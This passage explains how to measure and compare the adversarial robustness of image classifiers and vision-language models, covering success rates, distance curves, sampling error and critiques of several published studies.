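If every attack would eventually succeed, the success rate after a fixed number of steps measures how quickly attacks succeed. Suppose attacks on four images need 15, 25, 30 and 35 steps against model A, and 5, 10, 60 and 90 steps against model B. With a limit of 20 steps, the success rate is 25% against A and 50% against B, so A appears more robust. With a limit of 40 steps, the rate is 100% against A and still 50% against B, so B appears more robust.

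| Step limit | Success rate, model A | Success rate, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 25% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Model B looks easier to attack at 20 steps and harder at 40, but there is no difference at 100. When steps have a fixed size, the step limit also restricts how far the attack can move from the original image, so a low success rate can mean that the attack progressed slowly, that it could not move far enough, or both.

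A low step limit rarely reflects a real attacker's limits. Carlini and colleagues say there are few realistic situations in which someone can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Researchers choose such limits mainly to save computation.

An attack can have a success rate of zero simply because it takes too much computation to run. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), an older attack, changes a few pixels at a time and chooses them by searching over pairs of pixels. On ImageNet, this would take about 2³⁶ operations at every step, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recorded JSMA as failing every time. That 0% doesn't measure the robustness of Inception v3.

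Query limits are better justified, because an online service can restrict how often someone uses it. They also strongly affect the success rate. Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries per attack unremarkable for black-box methods, while Xu and colleagues cite a targeted hard-label attack that succeeds on 36% to 48% of ImageNet images with 5,000 queries. That attack would probably succeed more often with a higher limit.

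Carlini and colleagues accept a distance limit as a way to make the success rate of an unbounded attack informative. The researcher counts any image beyond a stated distance from the original as a failure, so the result measures bounded robustness. With a minimum-distance attack, one run gives the success rate at every possible limit.

Since each measured distance is an upper bound on the smallest distance that would succeed, the success rate at a given limit is a lower bound on the share of images that are vulnerable within it. This lower bound can be very loose for an attack that isn't designed to keep the distance small. If the attack stops at a distance of 3 when a successful image exists at a distance of 1, the original image is counted as a failure under a limit of 2, even though it is vulnerable within that limit.

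### Combining several attacks

When a researcher runs several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining the results image by image. Let s_a(x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on image x and 0 if it fails. The combined success rate is

$$\operatorname{mean}_{x}\; \max_{a}\; s_a(x)$$

An image counts as a success if any of the attacks succeeds on it. In the earlier example, a hard-label attack succeeded on 15 of the 20 images that a white-box attack missed, which raises the rate from 80% to 95%.

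Giving each model a single rate for the same set of attacks also avoids results in which model A looks more robust under one attack and model B under another. The comparison still requires the attacks to have the same goal and limits for both models.

In the 2017 competition, a high average accuracy over all attacks could hide a low accuracy under one of them. The winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that worked best against it. The defence in 24th place averaged 87.2%, and its lowest accuracy under any one attack was 53.6%. The organisers calculated these minimums using the worst attack for the whole dataset. Using the worst attack for each image separately would have given the same or lower figures.

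The success rate also tends to rise with the number of attempts per image. If each run from a random starting point has an independent 50% chance of success, one run succeeds on about half of the images, and at least one of five runs succeeds on about 97%. A fair comparison therefore needs the same attacks and the same number of runs per image for every model.

### Sampling error

Even if two rates use the same definitions, the difference between them may come from the particular images in the sample. For n independent images and a success rate p, the standard error, which is the typical size of this random variation, is

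$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 97% of images for model A and 95% for model B, and the models were tested on separate samples. The standard error of the 2-point difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two rates.

| Images per model | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.96 points | 1.0 |
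| 1,000 | 0.88 points | 2.3 |

If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least two points in either direction would occur about 31% of the time with 200 images and about 2% with 1,000. The smaller experiment gives little reason to think the models differ.

The standard error formula is unreliable at a 100% success rate, where it gives zero. An attack with a true failure rate of 1.5% would still succeed on all of 200 independent images about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 200 images can't rule out a failure rate of around that size. With 1,000 images, the corresponding failure rate is 0.3%.

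#### Testing both models on the same images

Most studies that compare two models attack both on the same images. The two sets of results are therefore not independent, because an image that is hard to attack on one model may also be hard to attack on the other. A paired test uses only the images on which the results differ, since images with the same result on both models don't show which model is easier to attack.

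With 1,000 shared images, the attack fails on 30 for model A and 50 for model B. The overlap between those failures matters a great deal:

| | All 30 failures overlap | No failures overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails on both models | 30 | 0 |
| Fails only on model A | 0 | 30 |
| Fails only on model B | 20 | 50 |
| Difference in standard errors | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The last row is the difference between the two "only" counts divided by the square root of their sum. This is the statistic for McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. Both columns have the same success rates, 97% and 95%, but the first column is much stronger evidence that the models differ. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the success rates alone, so a paper should also report the two "only" counts.

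An exact calculation is better when the attack's outcome differs between the two models on only a few images. With 200 images and the same rates, the attack fails on 6 images for one model and 10 for the other. If the 6 are all among the 10, the outcome differs on only four images, and on all four the attack fails only against the second model. Four fair coin tosses come up all heads or all tails 12.5% of the time, so even complete overlap is weak evidence of a difference between the models in a sample this small.

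#### Several targets per image

Attacking 200 images toward nine targets each gives 1,800 attempts, but not 1,800 independent ones, because some images are easy to attack toward every target. If the correlation between attempts on the same image is ρ and each image has k targets, the variance of the rate is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5, so the 1,800 attempts give about as much information as 360 independent ones. A researcher can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole images, with all their targets, and measuring how much the rate varies.

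None of these calculations accounts for the choice of models. Xu and colleagues' attack with "hen" as the target succeeded on 52.0% of images for Swin-T and 27.5% for Swin-S, two sizes of the same architecture. Testing more images would make each figure more precise, but would not show what rate to expect on a third Swin model.

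## Comparing architectures by rate and by distance

An unbounded attack that works will succeed on nearly every image whichever model it targets, so success rates can't show which of two models is harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell researchers to report the distortion an unbounded attack needed instead of its success rate. They consider a plot of the success rate at every distance the most useful way to present this, and the mean or median distance the most useful single number.

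### The curve of success against distance

Suppose an attack finds the smallest successful distance for every image. On model A this distance is 0.5 for half of the images and 3.0 for the rest. On model B it is 1.5 for every image. The attack reaches 100% on both models, but a cut-off separates them:

| Cut-off | Success rate, model A | Success rate, model B | Model that looks more robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
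| 1 | 50% | 0% | B |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | A |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | Neither |

Both rankings are correct, but they apply to different attackers. An attacker who can move an image by at most 1 succeeds more often against model A, while one who can move it by up to 2 succeeds more often against model B. A success rate at a single distance cut-off therefore compares the models for only one kind of attacker, whereas the whole curve compares them for all. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the distance axis until the curve reaches 100%, which here means up to 3.

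The mean distance is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

$$\text{mean distance} = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - \mathrm{ASR}(\epsilon)\big)\, d\epsilon$$

For model A, all images survive up to 0.5 and half survive from 0.5 to 3.0, so the area is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. For model B it is 1.5. Model A has the higher mean, although half of its images need only a third as much change as model B's.

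The median doesn't reliably show which model is more robust either. It is 1.5 for model B, but any number between 0.5 and 3.0 splits model A's images in half, and most software returns the midpoint, 1.75. If slightly more than half of model A's images had a distance of 0.5, its median would drop to 0.5 and model B would look three times as robust. A paper should print the curves when they cross, as these do. If one curve lies above the other at every distance, the mean, the median and every cut-off rank the models the same way, apart from ties.

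Distances also allow a check that success rates don't. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker could always substitute that image, so a claimed median distance of 12 for a model on MNIST must be wrong.

### Failed images

Many papers average the distance only over images where the attack succeeds. Suppose five images have smallest distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. A strong attack finds all five distances, and a weaker one fails on the last image.

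| | Strong attack | Weaker attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over successes | 4 | 2.5 |
| Median over successes | 3 | 2.5 |
| Median with the failure counted as infinitely far | 3 | 3 |

Both columns describe the same model, but the mean makes it look less robust under the weaker attack. A weaker attack can also make the model look more robust. If it had failed on the image at distance 1 instead, the mean over successes would rise to 4.75.

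Counting a failure as infinitely far works because the median depends only on the order of the distances, and it stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images. Failures can only raise the median. If the attack had failed on the image at distance 1, for example, the median would be 4 instead of 3. The distances from successful attacks can also only be too high, since each is an upper bound on the true minimum. A researcher who prefers a mean can replace each failure with the distance to the nearest photograph that the model already assigns to the target class, which is a finite upper bound.

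Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, when they tested a new method that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and to a coarser version of it with fewer brightness levels. They trained the same architecture, a ResNet-18, in several ways on CIFAR-10 and ran two minimum-distance attacks without a norm limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, but DeepFool failed on some.

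| Training method | Misclassified under DeepFool | Mean L2 distance, DeepFool | Mean L2 distance, Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.66% | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| On FGSM images | 95.12% | 0.306 | 0.078 |
| On PGD images | 90.78% | 1.098 | 0.697 |
| New method | 89.51% | 2.755 | 0.804 |

Addepalli and colleagues compare DeepFool's mean distances only between models on which it had similar success rates, which is sensible but not enough. DeepFool did about equally well on the PGD-trained network and the new one, and its distances make the new one look 2.5 times as robust, but by the Carlini-Wagner distances the difference is 15%. DeepFool's average distance on the new network is 3.4 times the Carlini-Wagner average, so it mostly found images much farther away than necessary. Training on FGSM images raised DeepFool's distances but lowered the Carlini-Wagner distances, so whether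 the training appears to have helped depends on the attack.

### Input size

Architectures often take images of different sizes, and the L2 distance grows with the number of values. If every value changes by c, the L2 distance is c√d, which for a colour image with n pixels a side is cn√3. The same change of one brightness level out of 255 therefore gives these distances:

| Pixels a side | L2 distance | Relative to 224 |
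| --- | --- | --- |
| 224 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 299 | 2.03 | 1.33 |
| 384 | 2.61 | 1.71 |

A model with 384-pixel inputs can thus look 71% more robust by L2 distance than one with 224-pixel inputs, even when the same change per pixel fools both. This also applies to changes that cover only part of the image. If an image with a small sticker on it is enlarged from 224 to 384 pixels, the sticker's L2 distance grows by a factor of about 1.71 because the sticker covers more pixels.

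Dividing the L2 distance by √d removes this effect and gives the root-mean-square change per value, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. The L-infinity distance needs no correction because it depends only on the largest change.

Another option is to treat the resizing step as part of each model. The attacker then changes the same 224-pixel picture for every model, each model enlarges it to the size it needs, and the gradient passes back through the enlargement. This puts the raw distances in the same units. It also matches the situation of an attacker who uploads a picture to a service without knowing how the service will resize it.

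### Eighteen ImageNet models in 2018

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran an early large comparison that shows why distances are useful and how they can mislead. They attacked 18 ImageNet networks from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. They drew 1,000 validation images at random and, for each model, excluded those it already misclassified. They gave each image a random target and a least-likely target, and also ran untargeted attacks.

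Targeted FGSM succeeded on less than 3% of images in every setting, and larger steps lowered its success rate. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks reached almost 100% success on almost all of the models. Iterative FGSM also did very well with only ten steps. The 18 models that Su and colleagues tested look nearly identical when compared only by success rate, whether the attack is strong or weak.

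#### What the distances showed

Distance was measured by searching for the smallest ε at which iterative FGSM succeeded and for the best weight in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Networks of the same family had similar distances, even when their sizes differed a lot. AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was the most robust, although the two VGG networks have more than twice as many. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks had slightly larger L-infinity distances.

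The families also differed in how well their adversarial images transferred. Across the 306 pairs of models, images built against one network mostly fooled only networks in the same family, but images built against VGG networks also fooled the other families.

#### The network that looked robust at κ = 40

MobileNet-0.50-160 is a small network for phones, with 1.4 million parameters and inputs of 160 by 160 pixels. When the attack had to give the target class a lead of κ = 40, its success rate on this network fell close to 0%. The network was one of the most vulnerable in the study by distance, although this low rate would make it look like one of the most robust. Su and colleagues attribute the low rate to the network's range of logits, the scale problem covered in the previous section, and conclude that success at a large κ can't be used to measure robustness.

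An error in their correction for input size strengthens this conclusion. They divided the L2 distances by the number of pixels instead of its square root, which over-corrects. The same change per pixel then gives a corrected distance 1.4 times as large for a network with 160×160 inputs as for one with 224×224 inputs. This favoured MobileNet-0.50-160, which still ranked near the bottom.

#### Accuracy against robustness

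The over-correction does more harm to the paper's best-known claim, that more accurate networks are less robust. Inception-v4, one of the more accurate networks, takes 299-pixel images, so its L2 score is 25% lower than a 224-pixel network would get for the same change per pixel. The L-infinity results don't have this fault, and they show the same trend:

$$L_\infty \text{ distance} \approx 0.029 \,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) + 0.062$$

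This gives a distance of about 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. The distance falls by about 0.02 each time the error rate halves.

But Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 models, those on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other model in the study was both more accurate and more robust. Robustness must fall as accuracy rises in any set of models chosen this way, because a model that was less accurate than another and no more robust would not be on the frontier. The fit therefore measures how steep the trade-off is among the best models and isn't evidence of a trade-off among networks in general. MobileNet-0.50-160 is 2.2 points more accurate than AlexNet and is at the opposite end of the robustness ranking. The line also can't hold for much more accurate models, because it reaches a distance of zero at about 88% accuracy.

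To check whether testing each model on different images had affected the trends, Su and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and found the same trends.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

All 18 of those models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Vision transformers, which became common later, let every patch of the picture use information from the others. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) report distances for both kinds in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. They ran the same attacks on eight ImageNet models to compare the attacks, but their results can also be used to compare the models.

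The attacks are hard-label. Sign-OPT, an existing method, searches for the direction from the original image to the nearest misclassified image. It measures the distance along the current direction by binary search, then tries many slightly different directions, with one query each, to see which shorten that distance. The new method, Prior-OPT, also tries the direction suggested by the gradient of a *surrogate*, another network that the attacker can inspect.

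Hard-label attacks always succeed when distance is unlimited, so Ma and colleagues count a success only if the final L2 distance is below √(0.001d), which is 12.27 for 224-pixel images and 16.38 for 299-pixel ones. This cut-off allows the same root-mean-square change at every input size, about 8 levels out of 255. At 224 pixels, it is therefore almost the same as the largest L2 distance within the usual L-infinity ball of 8/255.

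The table gives the untargeted results for the 224-pixel models after 10,000 queries per image, over 1,000 images.

| Model | Kind | Mean distance, Sign-OPT | Success rate | Mean distance, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | Transformer | 4.57 | 98.3% | 5.20 | 97.3% |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 4.75 | 95.9% | 2.16 | 100.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Convolutional | 5.11 | 95.4% | 2.69 | 99.7% |
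| SENet-154 | Convolutional | 5.11 | 93.5% | 3.39 | 98.9% |
| GC ViT | Transformer | 7.19 | 85.9% | 6.07 | 90.7% |
| Swin | Transformer | 9.90 | 74.7% | 9.63 | 73.0% |

Under Sign-OPT, ViT has the smallest mean distance in the table and Swin the largest, more than twice ViT's. Both are transformers, so an average over the three transformers would not describe any of them. The three convolutional networks have mean distances within 8% of each other.

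The two Inception networks in the study take 299-pixel images. Their mean distances under Sign-OPT, 8.13 and 8.79, are larger than GC ViT's, but rescaling them to 224 pixels gives 6.09 and 6.58, which are smaller than GC ViT's. The success rates, which use a scaled cut-off, are consistent with the rescaled distances: 91.9% and 89.8% for the Inception networks and 85.9% for GC ViT.

#### The surrogate changes the order

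With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ResNet-101 becomes the easiest model to attack, and its mean distance is less than half of ViT's. This is probably because the two ResNets belong to the same family, so ResNet-50's gradients are more useful for attacking ResNet-101 than for attacking a transformer. Using ConViT, a transformer, as the surrogate lowers ViT's mean distance to 3.75. Comparing architectures with only one surrogate therefore partly measures how closely each model resembles that surrogate.

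Using more surrogates narrows the differences between models. With five surrogates, Prior-OPT reduces the mean distance to 1.61 for ResNet-101, 2.16 for GC ViT and 2.58 for Swin. Swin's distance is then 1.6 times ResNet-101's, compared with 2.1 times under Sign-OPT. The lowest mean distance that Ma and colleagues report for ViT is 3.17, higher than for the other three models, but they attacked it with at most two surrogates. ViT looked weakest under Sign-OPT but could be the strongest of the four, or it could have faced weaker attacks.

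All of these distances are probably still far above the true minimum. In the white-box tests by Brendel and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-50 had a median distance of 0.40, even for targeted attacks, which are harder. A cut-off of 12.27 is about 30 times that.

Success rate and distance can both depend heavily on the attack. Ma and colleagues set up CLIP as a 1,000-class classifier and tested attacks on it with the same images, query limit and cut-off. Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images with a mean distance of 35.7, while Prior-OPT with five surrogates succeeded on 89.8% with a mean distance of 5.7. A reader who saw only the 19.4% would have greatly overestimated CLIP's robustness.

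### Phi-3.5-Vision: a robust model or a failed attack?

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) interpret a low success rate as robustness. They attacked four vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the question.

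The targeted attack takes two unrelated ImageNet photographs and changes the first to make the encoder's output for it resemble the output for the second. It runs for 50 steps, computes gradients through the encoder alone, and limits the change to ε in L-infinity norm. Another language model judges whether the attacked model's one-sentence description matches the target's. An untargeted version moves the encoder's output away from its original value and succeeds if the meaning of the description changes.

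| ε | Qwen2.5-VL, targeted | Granite-Vision, targeted | FastVLM, targeted | Phi-3.5-Vision, targeted | Phi-3.5-Vision, untargeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 9.2% | 41.2% | 26.4% | 2.0% | 93.0% |
| 0.10 | 20.9% | 47.1% | 27.7% | 1.6% | 95.7% |
| 0.20 | 25.0% | 45.9% | 29.5% | 1.6% | 97.1% |

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" to the targeted attack and suggest studying its architecture. The attack has a norm limit, so it could succeed less than 100% of the time without being faulty. Still, several details make a faulty attack a more likely explanation than a robust model.

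The success rate didn't rise with the limit. At ε = 0.20 the attacker may change every value by up to 51 levels out of 255, four times as much as at 0.05. The drop from 2.0% to 1.6% is about the size of the variation between runs, so the rate is best treated as flat. A sound attack should usually succeed more often when the limit is raised this much, as the attack on Qwen2.5-VL did.

The untargeted results show that Phi-3.5-Vision doesn't resist input changes in general, and that gradients through its encoder can lead to images that change the description. But moving away from one description is easier than reaching a particular other one, so these results don't prove that the targeted search should have worked.

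The 2% may not be real successes. Out of 1,000 random pairs, a few will show similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and the judge may accept those as matches without any attack. Zini and colleagues give no rate for unchanged photographs. If that rate is also about 2%, the result is no evidence that the attack worked on this model.

The encoders also give access to different internal layers, so Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to each model. If the version for Phi-3.5-Vision matched numbers that its language model barely uses, the loss could fall to zero without changing the description. They don't report the final loss or a test with more steps, either of which would help show whether this happened.

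Ma and colleagues also report targeted attacks on GC ViT with 20,000 queries. A version of Prior-OPT that used only the ResNet-50 gradient and no random directions got stuck and succeeded on 2.3% of images, while plain Sign-OPT succeeded on 61.2% with the same cut-off.

Four experiments would help to separate the explanations for Phi-3.5-Vision:

- Plot the encoder loss for some failed pairs. If the loss barely falls, the search is at fault. If it falls close to zero and the description still doesn't match, the attack is minimising the wrong quantity.
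- Double the number of steps, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for any attack.
- Raise ε to 1. The target photograph itself is then an allowed answer, so a low success rate would show that the search is failing.
- Start from the target photograph and move back toward the original for as long as the description still matches the target. This needs no gradients and gives a distance for every pair on all four models.

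The present figures show only that this attack rarely makes Phi-3.5-Vision predict the target class. If the model still needed much larger changes to the image than the other models did after these tests, it would be reasonable to call it robust to targeted attacks.

### Separating architecture from training

Even with accurate distances, a difference between two published networks can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the networks also differ in such things as training data, image augmentation, number of training passes and accuracy. Training can have a large effect. In the experiment by Addepalli and colleagues, all the CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, yet their mean Carlini-Wagner distances range from 0.078 to 0.804, a factor of ten. The distances for the eight ImageNet models under Sign-OPT differ by a factor of about two.

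That comparison mixes datasets and attacks, and most of the factor of ten comes from methods designed to make a network robust. Milder changes to training may matter much less. In the same experiment, a network trained with Mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of images, had a mean distance of 0.104, close to the ordinary network's 0.108. But a twofold difference between architectures is still small enough that training could explain some or all of it.

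The same doubt applies to the model families in Su and colleagues' study. Most of the accuracy figures for their models come from one software library, while those for AlexNet and the DenseNets come from two other sources. If the trained networks came from the same sources as the figures, AlexNet's lead could partly reflect its training. Networks of one family also tend to share training code, which would make them look alike for reasons other than their design.

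A made-up example shows how the confusion arises. Suppose researchers train two architectures with both an older and a newer recipe and measure these median distances:

| | Older recipe | Newer recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Transformer | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The architecture makes no difference here, but someone who downloads an old convolutional network and a new transformer will measure distances of 0.4 and 0.6, and may report that transformers are 50% more robust.

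Researchers can train both architectures on the same data with the same recipe, but it is harder to keep accuracy equal as well, because a recipe tuned for one architecture may suit the other badly. They can stop training the more accurate network early or make it smaller until the accuracies match, but this changes the network too. It is reasonable to report two comparisons, one with a shared recipe and one with the best recipe found for each architecture. If the architectures rank in the same order in both, the recipe is less likely to explain the difference between them.

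Each architecture also needs several networks, trained from different random starting weights, because testing more images on one network doesn't show how much the distance varies between training runs.

### Success rate as a measure of attack cost

One good reason to compare success rates even when every attack would eventually succeed is that some models take more work to fool. If model A is fooled after 10 steps and model B after 100, an attacker has to do more work against model B. Dong and colleagues make this argument in their benchmark, and plot success against the number of steps or queries as well as against distance, which is the usual curve. They call the model that takes more steps or queries to fool more resistant, even though the accuracy of both ends at zero.

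This comparison is most useful for hard-label attacks on an online service, where the attacker may have to pay for each query or stay below a query limit, but it still needs a cut-off on distance.

The order of the models can depend on the number of queries, just as it can depend on the distance. These are the mean distances under Sign-OPT for the two models with the smallest distances after 10,000 queries:

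| Queries | ViT | ResNet-101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 37.2 |
| 2,000 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| 5,000 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

ResNet-101 is easier to attack with 2,000 queries, but ViT is slightly easier with 5,000 or more. Ma and colleagues also report the area under the curve of mean distance against queries, which is smaller when the distance falls quickly. The area is about 102,000 for ResNet-101 and 111,000 for ViT, so ResNet-101 is easier to attack by this measure, even though its final distance is larger. This area depends heavily on the first few thousand queries, when distances are largest. It is a different measure from the area above a curve of success against distance.

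The same number of queries can require different amounts of computation on different models. With Sign-OPT, 10,000 queries took 88 seconds on Swin and 197 seconds on SENet-154 on the same kind of graphics card. Ma and colleagues argue that queries are the main limit in real black-box attacks, which makes them the right unit there. For a white-box attacker who runs the model on their own machine, seconds or arithmetic operations are better units. A fair white-box comparison also requires tuning the step size for each model.

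Query counts, like distances, can be summarized by a median that treats failures as infinite. In the targeted tests on GC ViT, Sign-OPT had brought 48.8% of images within the cut-off after 15,000 queries and 57.5% after 18,000, so its median was between 15,000 and 18,000 queries. The median for Prior-OPT with two surrogates was between 12,000 and 15,000. Both medians are upper bounds on what the most query-efficient attack possible would need, and a better attack could lower them more for one architecture than for another.
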